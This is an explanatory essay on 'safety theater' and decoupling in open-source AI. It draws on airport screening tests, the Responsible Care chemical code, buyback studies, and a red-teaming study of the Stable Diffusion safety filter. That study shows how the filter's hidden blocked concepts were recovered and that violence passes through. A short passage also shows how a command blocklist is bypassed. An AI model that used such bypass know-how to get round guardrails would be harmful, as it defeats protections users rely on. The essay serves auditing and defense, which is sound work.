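# Safety theater in open-source AI projects and how to tell it from real safeguards

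## What security theater and decoupling mean

Safety theater in AI is a display of concern for safety that does little to prevent harm. The phrase adapts "security theater", a term that came from debates about guards, checkpoints and computer security. Safety theater overlaps with what sociologists call "decoupling", in which an organization's formal policies have little to do with its daily work or its results. Both ideas suit open-source AI because developers publish their safety claims next to the code, so anyone willing to take the time can compare the two.

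Larkspur, an invented project, is an agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. It sorts its user's email, edits files and pays small invoices. In the README, the page that visitors to a project see first, the developers write that an "ethics engine" reviews every action before it happens. The engine is a 300-line file called ethics.py, with a function that takes a proposed action and returns "approve" or "refuse", and it passes its own automatic tests. But the function's name appears nowhere in the rest of the program. The main loop carries out whatever action the language model proposes, so deleting ethics.py would not change how Larkspur behaves.

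None of this proves bad faith. A volunteer may have written the engine and left before connecting it, or someone else may have accidentally removed the call to it while rewriting the main loop. Either way, the risk is the same for a user who gave the program access to a bank account because of that sentence in the README.

Open-source AI projects come in several forms. Some developers publish ordinary program code under a license that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An agent like Larkspur usually wraps public code around a model, which may be open-weight or may run behind a company's paid service. The form determines how an outsider can check a safeguard (any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, whether code, training, document or procedure). A guardrail is software that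 checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and a programmer can trace the code to see whether that check runs at all. Training is harder to check, because reading a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, does not show how the model answers a dangerous request. To find out, someone has to send the model such a request.

Publishing code lets anyone inspect it but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, was in public code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. People who install an agent to save time are unlikely to read its source first. A missing function call is also harder to spot than a faulty line because there is no line to look at.

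### The feeling of security and the fact of it

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, introduced the term "security theater" in the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. The idea rests on the distinction between feeling secure and being secure. Schneier wrote in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that the word "security" covers both, and that a person can have either without the other. Actual security depends on how likely each kind of harm is and how much a countermeasure lowers that likelihood, while the feeling depends on how people react to the risk and to the countermeasure.

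*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theater by its effect, as measures that reassure people but leave them no safer than before. One example is the guard in an office lobby who looks at photo IDs. Schneier observes that nobody has ever explained why knowing that a visitor owns an ID card makes a building safer. Another example is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with no bullets in their guns in the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

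*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007), an earlier essay, defines the term slightly differently, as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". The two definitions differ on a measure that doesn't work but whose makers sincerely expected it to. Such a measure is theater under the 2009 definition because of its effect, but not under the 2007 one, because its makers had another purpose. The 2009 definition is more useful for software, since an outsider can test a measure's effects but can seldom establish its purpose. However, it should be relaxed to include measures that do very little, not just those that do nothing.

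Schneier attributes the prevalence of security theater mostly to politics. Frightened people want something done, leaders want to be seen doing it, and the measures that work best against terrorism (investigation, intelligence, emergency response) are largely invisible. So leaders tend to respond to the details of the last attack. Airports screen shoes and confiscate liquids, and the next attacker picks another hiding place. Schneier calls the overly specific scenarios behind such measures "movie-plot threats".

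Blocklists, which forbid known bad items and permit everything else, have the same weakness. An agent's blocklist might contain "rm -rf", a common command for deleting a whole directory, but still allow "find" with the "-delete" option, which removes the same files. An allowlist permits only known good items, which is safer but more annoying. Whether a blocklist is worth having depends on the threat model, a statement of who or what a safeguard is meant to stop and under which conditions. A short list of dangerous commands may help a good deal against a model that occasionally proposes a clumsy deletion, but it does much less against a stranger who hides instructions in an email that the agent will read.

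### The 2015 tests of US airport screening

Airport screening is the standard example of security theater, and one of the few whose effect has been measured. In June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that Department of Homeland Security (DHS) investigators had posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, an investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

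Officials briefed on the report gave that figure to ABC, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). John Roth, then the department's Inspector General, whose office ran the tests, told a House committee in November that the TSA had classified the official results, which he called "disappointing and troubling" (Roth, 2015, *TSA: Security Gaps*). ABC wrote of "dozens" of airports, but Roth's testimony, the better source for the number, describes multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them.

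Recall and precision can describe this result and apply equally to software. Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches, which here was 3 in 70, or about 4 percent. Seventy trials is a small sample, but if the trials were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs only from about 1 to 12 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It can't be calculated from these tests because every tester carried something forbidden, and one would also need to know how many harmless passengers the screeners stopped. Both measures matter because a check that flags everyone has perfect recall but is useless.

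Roth said the 2015 testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that they tested the checkpoint as a whole under real-world conditions. His account counters the objection that the tests were unfairly hard, which John Pistole had suggested in 2013, as head of the TSA, by describing covert testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Zenko also notes in *How Not to Red Team* that the auditors were not especially skilled at playing the attacker, so a capable adversary might have done better. Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and added that auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". Larkspur's engine is similarly missing from its main loop.

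A low detection rate alone does not make a checkpoint theater. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, repeats a long-held view that screeners "don't have to be perfect; they just have to be good enough". Getting caught with a bomb means arrest and the end of the plot, so a decent chance of detection deters plotters even if many weapons get through. That argument fails when screeners miss 95 percent of weapons, because a plotter can plan around those odds. The tests did not measure how often screeners catch passengers who forget a pistol in a handbag, which they may do much more often. Against somebody who hides a weapon on purpose, the checkpoints of 2015 made passengers feel much safer than they were.

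The later evidence is thinner. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the failure rate in a new round of tests was 80 percent and were told they were "in the ballpark", which is weak evidence for any exact number. DHS OIG's public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms vulnerabilities in screener performance and equipment. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described another classified audit, in which investigators questioned a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Schneier had used shoe screening as an example of guarding against the last plot. The investigators' concern suggests that it may have been useful, but outsiders can't tell without published detection rates.

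### Schneier's defense of theater

Schneier does not condemn all security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* starts with a maternity ward where every newborn wears an ankle radio tag that sets off an alarm if it passes the door. The United States had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years and about 4 million births a year, so the risk was 1 in 375,000. Infant mortality was 1 in 145, so the tags can prevent very little harm by comparison. Schneier thinks hospitals use them mainly because they are a cheap way to let parents relax when a nurse takes the baby away for a test.

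Schneier argues that people make poor decisions whenever they feel more or less safe than they are. When fear exceeds the risk, a measure that only reduces fear brings the two closer together. His example is tamper-resistant drug packaging, which makers introduced in the 1980s after some highly publicized poisonings. A syringe can pierce the seal, but the packaging brought public fear down toward a risk that was minimal all along. The troops with empty guns probably did some good too, by persuading nervous people that it was safe to fly. Such measures can also help a hospital facing a lawsuit, because a jury will weigh a weeping mother as well as the abduction statistics.

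Schneier heavily qualifies this defense. He says that theater takes money and time and reduces freedom, that most of it isn't worth this, and that politicians and companies usually use it instead of doing the hard work. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a 2008 account of one of his talks, reports an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it.

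This defense of security theater rarely applies to AI agents, because it requires somebody to know the true risk and the public to overestimate it. Hospitals had decades of abduction counts, but Larkspur's developers have no comparable count of how often their agent does damage. Reassurance can also increase the risk itself. A tag doesn't lead parents to leave their baby with strangers, but a user who believes in the ethics engine may well give Larkspur more passwords.

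### Why organizations adopt measures that do little

Fear and politics explain security theater in airports better than they explain safety theater in a README. An older sociological account relies on neither. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations have so much formal structure if it often fails to steer the work. Theories of the time held that organizations have departments, rules and programs because these coordinate work efficiently. Yet researchers who watched organizations at work kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to coordinate anything.

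Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions, schools and public opinion together determine what people believe a proper organization should have, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety program. They call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted as the rational way to reach a goal, whatever the results. The term doesn't imply that the beliefs are false.

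An organization gains legitimacy by adopting the features people expect it to have, whether or not they work. Legitimacy brings money, staff and protection from blame. For example, No Smoking signs protect a firm from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement", and economic forecasts reassure investors even if perhaps nobody reads them. A firm without the expected features looks careless, even if it performs well.

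The rules can conflict with the organization's work because they are too general for particular cases. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a given class. Ceremony also costs money that production could use, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways the organization could respond. It can refuse the rules, shut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform, but it would lose support in each case.

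On this account, organizations decouple by keeping their structure on display while letting staff work as practical needs dictate. Their goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients", and data on cure rates become hard to find. Inspection is a threat because it would put the inconsistencies on record, so managers minimize it or turn it into a ritual, and rely on confidence and good faith instead. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, since that is more stable than checking.

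Senate testimony from inside the TSA gives an example of such inspection, in which the agency tested its officers but attached the consequences to something else. Roering (2015) described a daily dashboard that listed passenger wait times first. Local staff also tested every month whether officers could detect weapons and explosives, but the agency didn't tie those tests to any performance metric, and an officer who failed got basic remedial training.

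Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence such ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the best way to get people to make an effort. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly. Their paper is theoretical and offers illustrations and propositions for others to test. Empirical evidence came later, notably from the chemical industry's Responsible Care code.

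The argument also applies to open-source AI, with some adjustment. An ethics statement, a security policy file and a module with "guard" in its name are now expected parts of a project, and a developer can copy any of them from another repository in minutes. Most such projects have no accreditors and hardly any management, but they do want users, contributors and sometimes funding. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. They note that customers can inspect a car, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. A safeguard's output is harm that did not happen, which is also hard to judge, although its code is easier to judge for anyone willing to read it.

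### The policy-practice gap and the means-ends gap

For a long time, researchers used "decoupling" mainly for rules that organizations stated but did not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a policy-practice gap and distinguish it from a means-ends gap, in which an organization carries out a measure but the measure does not produce the intended result.

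Larkspur as first described has a policy-practice gap because the developers promise a review of every action and no review happens. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) name two causes for this kind of gap, lack of will and lack of capacity. Either could be the cause here, and volunteer projects are often short of capacity.

Now suppose the developers connect the engine. Every action goes through it, and the log shows thousands of completed reviews. But the function only searches the language model's short description of each action for twenty forbidden words. A payment to a fraudster goes through because the model describes it as "pay invoice 1182", which contains none of those words. The developers have closed the policy-practice gap by carrying out the reviews, but the reviews don't reliably stop harmful actions, which is a means-ends gap.

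Suppose instead that the engine sends each action to an outside service for approval, and the service goes down for a week. When a check breaks or gives no answer, a fail-open system allows the action and a fail-closed system blocks it. If Larkspur fails open, the engine runs on every action that week and stops none of them. Failing open can be sensible for sorting newsletters, but it is a poor choice for payments. Users can't judge the choice unless the developers tell them which one they made.

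Auditors can often find a policy-practice gap by searching the code or looking at the log. To find a means-ends gap, they have to feed the system harmful actions and count how many it stops, because an auditor who asks only whether the check ran will pass the twenty-word engine.

Bromley and Powell think the means-ends gap is now the more common and more consequential of the two. Pressure for accountability pushes organizations to do what they announce, but what they do may have little connection to the intended result. Where that connection is hard to see, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complicated, reform to continue without end, and resources to drift away from the core goals. A guardrail project could easily follow this pattern by adding a rule after every bypass and building a dashboard to count the rules.

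In a related study, Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, but that shared label revealed little. The plans varied remarkably, and while some leaders had become fervent believers in planning, others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. Bromley and colleagues use "ends" more broadly than a software auditor needs to. They would count a recycling scheme as decoupled if it recycled well but had little to do with the organization's core goal. For a safeguard, the relevant end is reducing harm from the system.

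### Telling theater from partial safeguards, bugs, stubs and lies

Many weak or missing safeguards are not theater. The same ethics engine could fit any of five descriptions, depending on its state and what the developers tell users.

| Description | State of the engine | What the developers tell users |
|---|---|---|
| Theater | It checks for twenty words and misses nearly every harmful action | It reviews every action for ethical problems |
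| Partial safeguard | It caps payments at $100 a day and does nothing else | It caps payments and does not review email or file changes |
| Bug | It worked until last week's update broke the call | It reviews every action; they repair it once someone reports the fault |
| Unfinished stub | It approves everything, and a comment in the code marks it "to do" | Nothing yet, or that they plan to build it |
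| Lie | Nothing calls it, and the developers know that | It reviews every action |

The terms "theater," "bug" and "lie" can all apply to the same safeguard because they describe different things. "Theater" compares a measure's effect on people's safety with its effect on their confidence. "Bug" gives a cause, and "lie" concerns what somebody knew. A lie about a safeguard will usually produce theater, but it isn't the only way theater can arise.

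Critics misjudge partial safeguards most often. A filter that catches 60 percent of harmful requests is a real safeguard if it faces the kind of requests it was built for and its developers publish that rate. But the argument that airport security needs only a moderate chance of catching an attacker transfers badly to software, because a would-be bomber risks prison on the first attempt, while somebody who downloads a guardrail can attack a private copy repeatedly without risk. If a filter stops 90 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, chance of getting at least one through. Against ordinary accidents, where nobody keeps retrying, the same filter prevents nine failures in ten. Its developers can honestly call it a safeguard against accidents, but if they call it protection against attackers, they give users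 a false sense of security.

Bugs and stubs can become theater. Every safeguard breaks occasionally, and a bug that someone fixes within a week is ordinary engineering. But if users report the bug and the safeguard is still listed in the README as working a year later, the bug has become theater. A stub labeled as a stub is harmless because it reassures nobody. Once a developer lists it as a feature, it reassures people, even if the developer sincerely plans to finish it next month.

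The definition leaves out intent because users are equally exposed whether or not anyone meant to deceive them, and because a repository shows what the code does and when it changed but very seldom what anybody believed. Research on companies also gives reason to doubt that decoupling is usually intentional. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where they left the response to local units without firmwide coordination, the decoupling could be intentional or emergent (unplanned). Open-source projects have even less central coordination than multinationals. If one person writes the README and another rewrites the main loop, the two can stop matching without anyone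 trying to deceive users.

Accusing a developer of lying therefore requires separate evidence, such as a message in which the developer acknowledges that the engine does nothing and decides to keep advertising it.

Critics commonly use two related terms, ethics-washing and safety-washing, to accuse somebody of a motive. Ethics-washing means using principles, boards or statements about ethics to win trust or hold off regulation without a matching change in conduct. Safety-washing means presenting an AI product or research result as safer, or as more of an advance in safety, than the evidence supports. A gap between claim and effect does not establish a motive. Interview studies of ethics staff in AI companies describe people with a mandate but little power to change a product, and under those conditions either practice could happen without anyone planning it.

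## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Responsible Care is a code of environmental and safety practices that the main trade association of the US chemical industry adopted in 1989. It is one of the best-measured cases of decoupling because US law requires chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners follow the code. Researchers could therefore compare the emissions of companies that had promised to follow the code with those of companies that hadn't, without guessing at motives.

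### What members promised

In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to improve its own reputation while others polluted.

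The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt them. The codes prescribed activities but not results, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

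Members graded their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by their chief executive. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the code at first had no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew each member's progress. The association had reasons to be lenient, because antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another and a trade association depends on dues from companies that can quit. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintains that it never expelled anyone.

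### Comparing members with non-members

Scholars disagreed about whether a code without penalties could work. Some expected companies to join for the reputation without making the effort. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new values and shared know-how would be enough. King and Lenox tested this using data from the government's Toxic Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

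The inventory covers both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and methanol, so a simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. King and Lenox therefore divided the emissions of each of 246 chemicals by the amount of that chemical that requires emergency action if accidentally released, before adding them up. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

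They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, separately for each narrow branch of the industry and each year:

relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

Here E is the plant's toxicity-weighted emissions, s is its size in employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit that branch in that year. A positive standardized score means that a plant is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average over its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

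Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. That difference is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but unlikely to be due to chance. In a second analysis, of total rather than relative emissions, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised cleaner plants. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the code probably wasn't the cause. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

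### Dirtier firms had more reason to join

Companies chose whether to join, and King and Lenox found that members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. Members also polluted more than their peers and were concentrated in dirtier branches of the industry. Heavy polluters gain more from the protection of a respectable program. Their higher pollution at the start could bias the comparison with non-members in either direction, because a dirty plant may have cheap improvements left to make or may have old equipment that is expensive to replace.

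King and Lenox obtained the result above after adjusting for each firm's starting emissions, branch, size, visibility and focus on chemicals. They then used a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. In that model the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. However, the model can estimate the code's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few. King and Lenox advised caution about saying that the code slowed improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up. They also acknowledged that members might simply have reported their emissions more fully.

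The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger looked for a better answer to the selection problem. Their early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticizes the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant sizes in earlier years. These figures were ratios of one year's output to the previous year's, and a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

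Their solution was an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on the pollution being measured. For example, local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change in Louisiana's pollution that tracks the pressure in New Jersey is probably an effect of membership. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up another.

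The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated from 3,278 plants that Responsible Care membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase canceled roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no effect on pollution per employee, with increases of 7 to 9 percent in some analyses. Neither the draft nor the published version found an average reduction.

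The program looks much better on accidents. For the same years, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of this benefit is also uncertain. Results may be better for accidents than for emissions because an explosion badly harms the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

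Responsible Care was therefore not entirely theater. It seems to have been a real safeguard against accidents but a poor one against pollution, although the same name and logo covered both. It may also have helped the industry's reputation, which was half of its purpose. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. People could reasonably have trusted the industry somewhat more because it had fewer accidents, but not because of its emissions record.

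### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association was replacing the old codes. Its spokesman, Yosie, answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to the new management system and to the program's formal recognition at that year's Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. The second part of that answer fits the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, because it offers outside approval as evidence instead of emissions data.

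Certification by outside auditors became mandatory in 2005, which fixed the most obvious weakness of the original code. The trade magazine Quality Digest described certification as covering both headquarters and individual plants, and said members also had to report performance data for publication. The auditors are independent firms monitored by a national accreditation board, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System*.

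The audits are narrower than the word "certified" may suggest. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* requires a company to show that it has a system for planning, acting, checking and correcting. Nash noticed the same limit in the voluntary reviews the association offered from 1994. Reviewers confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not evaluate whether the plan worked.

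Two studies then tested whether certification made a difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they give little support to King's remark, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his research with helping the program "achieve its promise".

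These results also help identify the kind of decoupling. The 1990s emissions data can't show whether members skipped the practices (a policy-practice gap) or carried them out to no effect (a means-ends gap). Certification should have made skipping them much harder. If it had no effect on emissions, a means-ends gap is the likelier explanation for the later years.

### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not make

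Some promises are easier to check because the promised act is on record. In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. The board announces how many shares the company may buy, and the share price usually rises, but the company doesn't have to buy any.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, compared announced and actual share purchases at 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year, a company with an open plan bought 9 percent of the shares available under it. On companies' earlier plans, the average shortfall was 57 percent. Researchers can find this gap without a model of normal behavior by comparing actual purchases with the announced number.

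The comparison between companies was meant to explain who followed through. Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because he or she had chosen many of its directors, and when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfinished. Westphal and Zajac interpret this as executives keeping control of the cash and learning from one another that they could. But the effect of power was small. An increase of one standard deviation lowered yearly buying by about 0.4 percentage points, from the average of 9 percent.

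A lawsuit or a price war can also stop a buyback that a board sincerely planned. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are unlikely to be more common at companies with powerful chief executives. Financial trouble is a more systematic cause. Ikenberry, a longtime buyback researcher, told the University of Illinois News Bureau about a study of more than 7,600 programs in which companies showing signs of distress were less likely to follow through. Some may have been bluffing and others may have run out of money, but the purchase record looks the same in both cases.

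Westphal and Zajac report no sign that investors valued buyback plans less as evidence of unfinished ones accumulated. Their earlier study of more than 400 corporations, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), found that share prices could also rise when companies adopted long-term incentive plans for executives and never used them. Adopting such a plan made more substantive reforms less likely, so an empty measure can do harm by taking the place of a working one.

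Disclosure may have helped. Starting in January 2004, US regulators required companies to report their actual purchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure* (2007) tracks 365 programs announced that year and finds that companies had become more likely to complete their programs. This compares one period with another, so a change in market conditions could explain part of the improvement.

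### Companies that talk about AI

Lenders may reward talk about AI in the same way. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2024. AI washing means presenting a company as more advanced in AI than it is. To measure it, they counted AI-related words in each company's annual reports and predicted that count from its AI patents, finances and industry. They classed a company as an AI washer if it used more AI words than predicted, on average over the years before 2021.

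Before 2021, when the average cost of debt was about 1.7 percent, these companies paid roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less than others. In 2021 China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, and most of the lenders' reward for exaggeration disappeared, with the difference shrinking to between 0.10 and 0.15 points. After adjusting for company finances and for trends in each industry and province, Xu and colleagues estimate that the washers' borrowing costs rose by 0.125 points relative to those of other companies. Costs rose by 0.18 points for the third of washers with the most exaggerated reports, but there was no statistically significant change for the third with the least exaggerated.

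Xu and colleagues think the plan gave lenders a reason to check AI claims against patents. That is plausible, but they did not observe lenders doing this, and the raw difference had already begun to narrow the year before.

The larger problem is that patents measure invention, not use. A factory that runs well on purchased AI software may have no AI patents and would look like a washer. The estimate stays similar (0.11 points) when software and telecommunications companies, which often keep their methods secret, are excluded, but this doesn't address companies that buy their AI. Xu and colleagues call the behavior strategic deception, partly because companies with higher scores were more likely to receive innovation subsidies and to break regulations later. Those correlations make the measure more credible but don't show that any particular company lied.

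### What open-source projects can supply

A study like King and Lenox's needs a public promise, a measure of the outcome that the promiser doesn't control, and a comparison group. Open-source projects document their promises better than most companies do, because the version history usually shows when someone added or changed a claim in the README. Because the code is public, there is often also a record of whether the developer carried out the promise, as there is for buybacks.

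Data on outcomes are much harder to get. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and open-source AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. Nobody has to report the invoices that Larkspur wrongly pays on a private computer. The number of complaints on the project's page depends on how many people use Larkspur and how closely they watch it. Tests with harmful tasks fill only part of this gap because they measure performance on the chosen tasks, not harm in ordinary use.

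Comparing projects that have guardrails with projects that don't would bring back the selection problem. Developers have more reason to add a guardrail to an agent that spends money than to one that summarizes the news, so the guarded agents might cause more damage even if every guardrail worked. But open code allows a test that was never possible with chemical plants, in which a tester runs two copies of Larkspur on the same tasks, one with the ethics engine and one without it, and repeats each task because a language model's answers vary. This works best when the model is also open-weight. If the model runs on a company's service, the company may change it between runs, and the tester can't switch off any safeguards inside it.

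## The Stable Diffusion safety filter

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. When Stability AI released it publicly in August 2022, it came with a "safety checker" module that replaced any picture it classed as unsafe with a black one. Unlike Larkspur's ethics engine, this module was connected and ran on every picture by default. But the people who relied on it had no practical way to find out which kinds of picture it could catch.

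Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers on August 10 and opened the model to everyone 12 days later. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), who worked out what the filter covered, report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the developers added it only three days before the public release.

### How the check works

The filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 768) that represents its content. Because of that training, a picture's embedding lies close to the embedding of a caption that fits it, so a program can guess what a picture shows by checking which words have embeddings close to the picture's.

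The filter's developers ran 17 words and phrases through CLIP and stored the resulting embeddings. Each new picture then goes through four steps:

1. The program runs the finished picture through CLIP to get its embedding.
2. It calculates how similar that embedding is to each of the 17 stored ones.
3. It compares each similarity with a threshold that the developers chose for that concept.
4. If any similarity is above its threshold, the user gets a black picture. Otherwise the user gets the original.

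The measure in the second step is cosine similarity, which depends on how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b it is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A picture and a matching caption usually score far below 1, so the thresholds were all close to 0.2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stored concept is nudity and its threshold is 0.20. A nude portrait scores 0.24, so the user gets a black picture, regardless of its scores for the other 16 concepts. A picture of a bloody battlefield scores at most 0.15 for any of the 17 concepts, which is below every threshold, so the user sees it. The code works correctly in both cases, and the battlefield picture passes because nobody stored a concept for blood or injuries.

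The developers also stored three "special care" concepts. If a picture is close enough to one of these, the program lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. A picture that scores 0.195 for nudity would normally pass, but the filter would block it if it also matched a special care concept.

In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes getting a black picture while trying to illustrate a blog post with dolphins. The code records internally which concepts a picture matched, but users saw only a warning that mentioned "potential NSFW content" (not safe for work) and suggested trying again.

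### What Rando and colleagues found in the code

Rando and colleagues found no documentation of the filter's design, so they worked out its steps from the public code. The code included the thresholds and the embeddings, which are thousands of numbers, but not the words they stood for, so the list of blocked subjects was not readable.

To recover the words, they ran a long list of candidates through the same version of CLIP and looked for embeddings that matched the stored ones. This took about a minute on a rented graphics processor. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and made close guesses at the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. None concerned violence or gore, and the filter let violent pictures through when they tested it. The special care concepts all described children, which made the filter stricter about sexual pictures of children but not about violent ones.

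After the paper came out, its authors learned that a plain list of the concepts already existed in a repository belonging to LAION, the group behind the model's training data. Nothing in the repository indicated that Stable Diffusion used the list. The list confirmed the words they had recovered, but it had five special care concepts where the filter had three, so even someone who found it would have been slightly misled.

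The filter was a real but rough safeguard against sexual content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labeled pictures. It scored the Stable Diffusion filter only on sexual content, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The filter scored 0.833 on pictures from the web but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was meant to check. If precision and recall were equal, 0.727 would mean that the filter missed about 27 percent of sexual pictures and that about 27 percent of the pictures it blocked were harmless. The three labelers agreed only moderately with one another, so some of these errors may be debatable.

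Some false alarms depended on who was in the picture. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the term "NSFW", which users could not have predicted from the module's name.

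### Hidden scope as a form of theater

The filter did nothing to block violence or gore. Boykis quotes the model card (the document published with a model that describes its uses, limits and evaluations), which listed "representations of egregious violence and gore" as misuse. The card didn't state that the filter would enforce that list, but someone who read it and then saw that the software had a safety checker could easily assume that the checker blocked gore.

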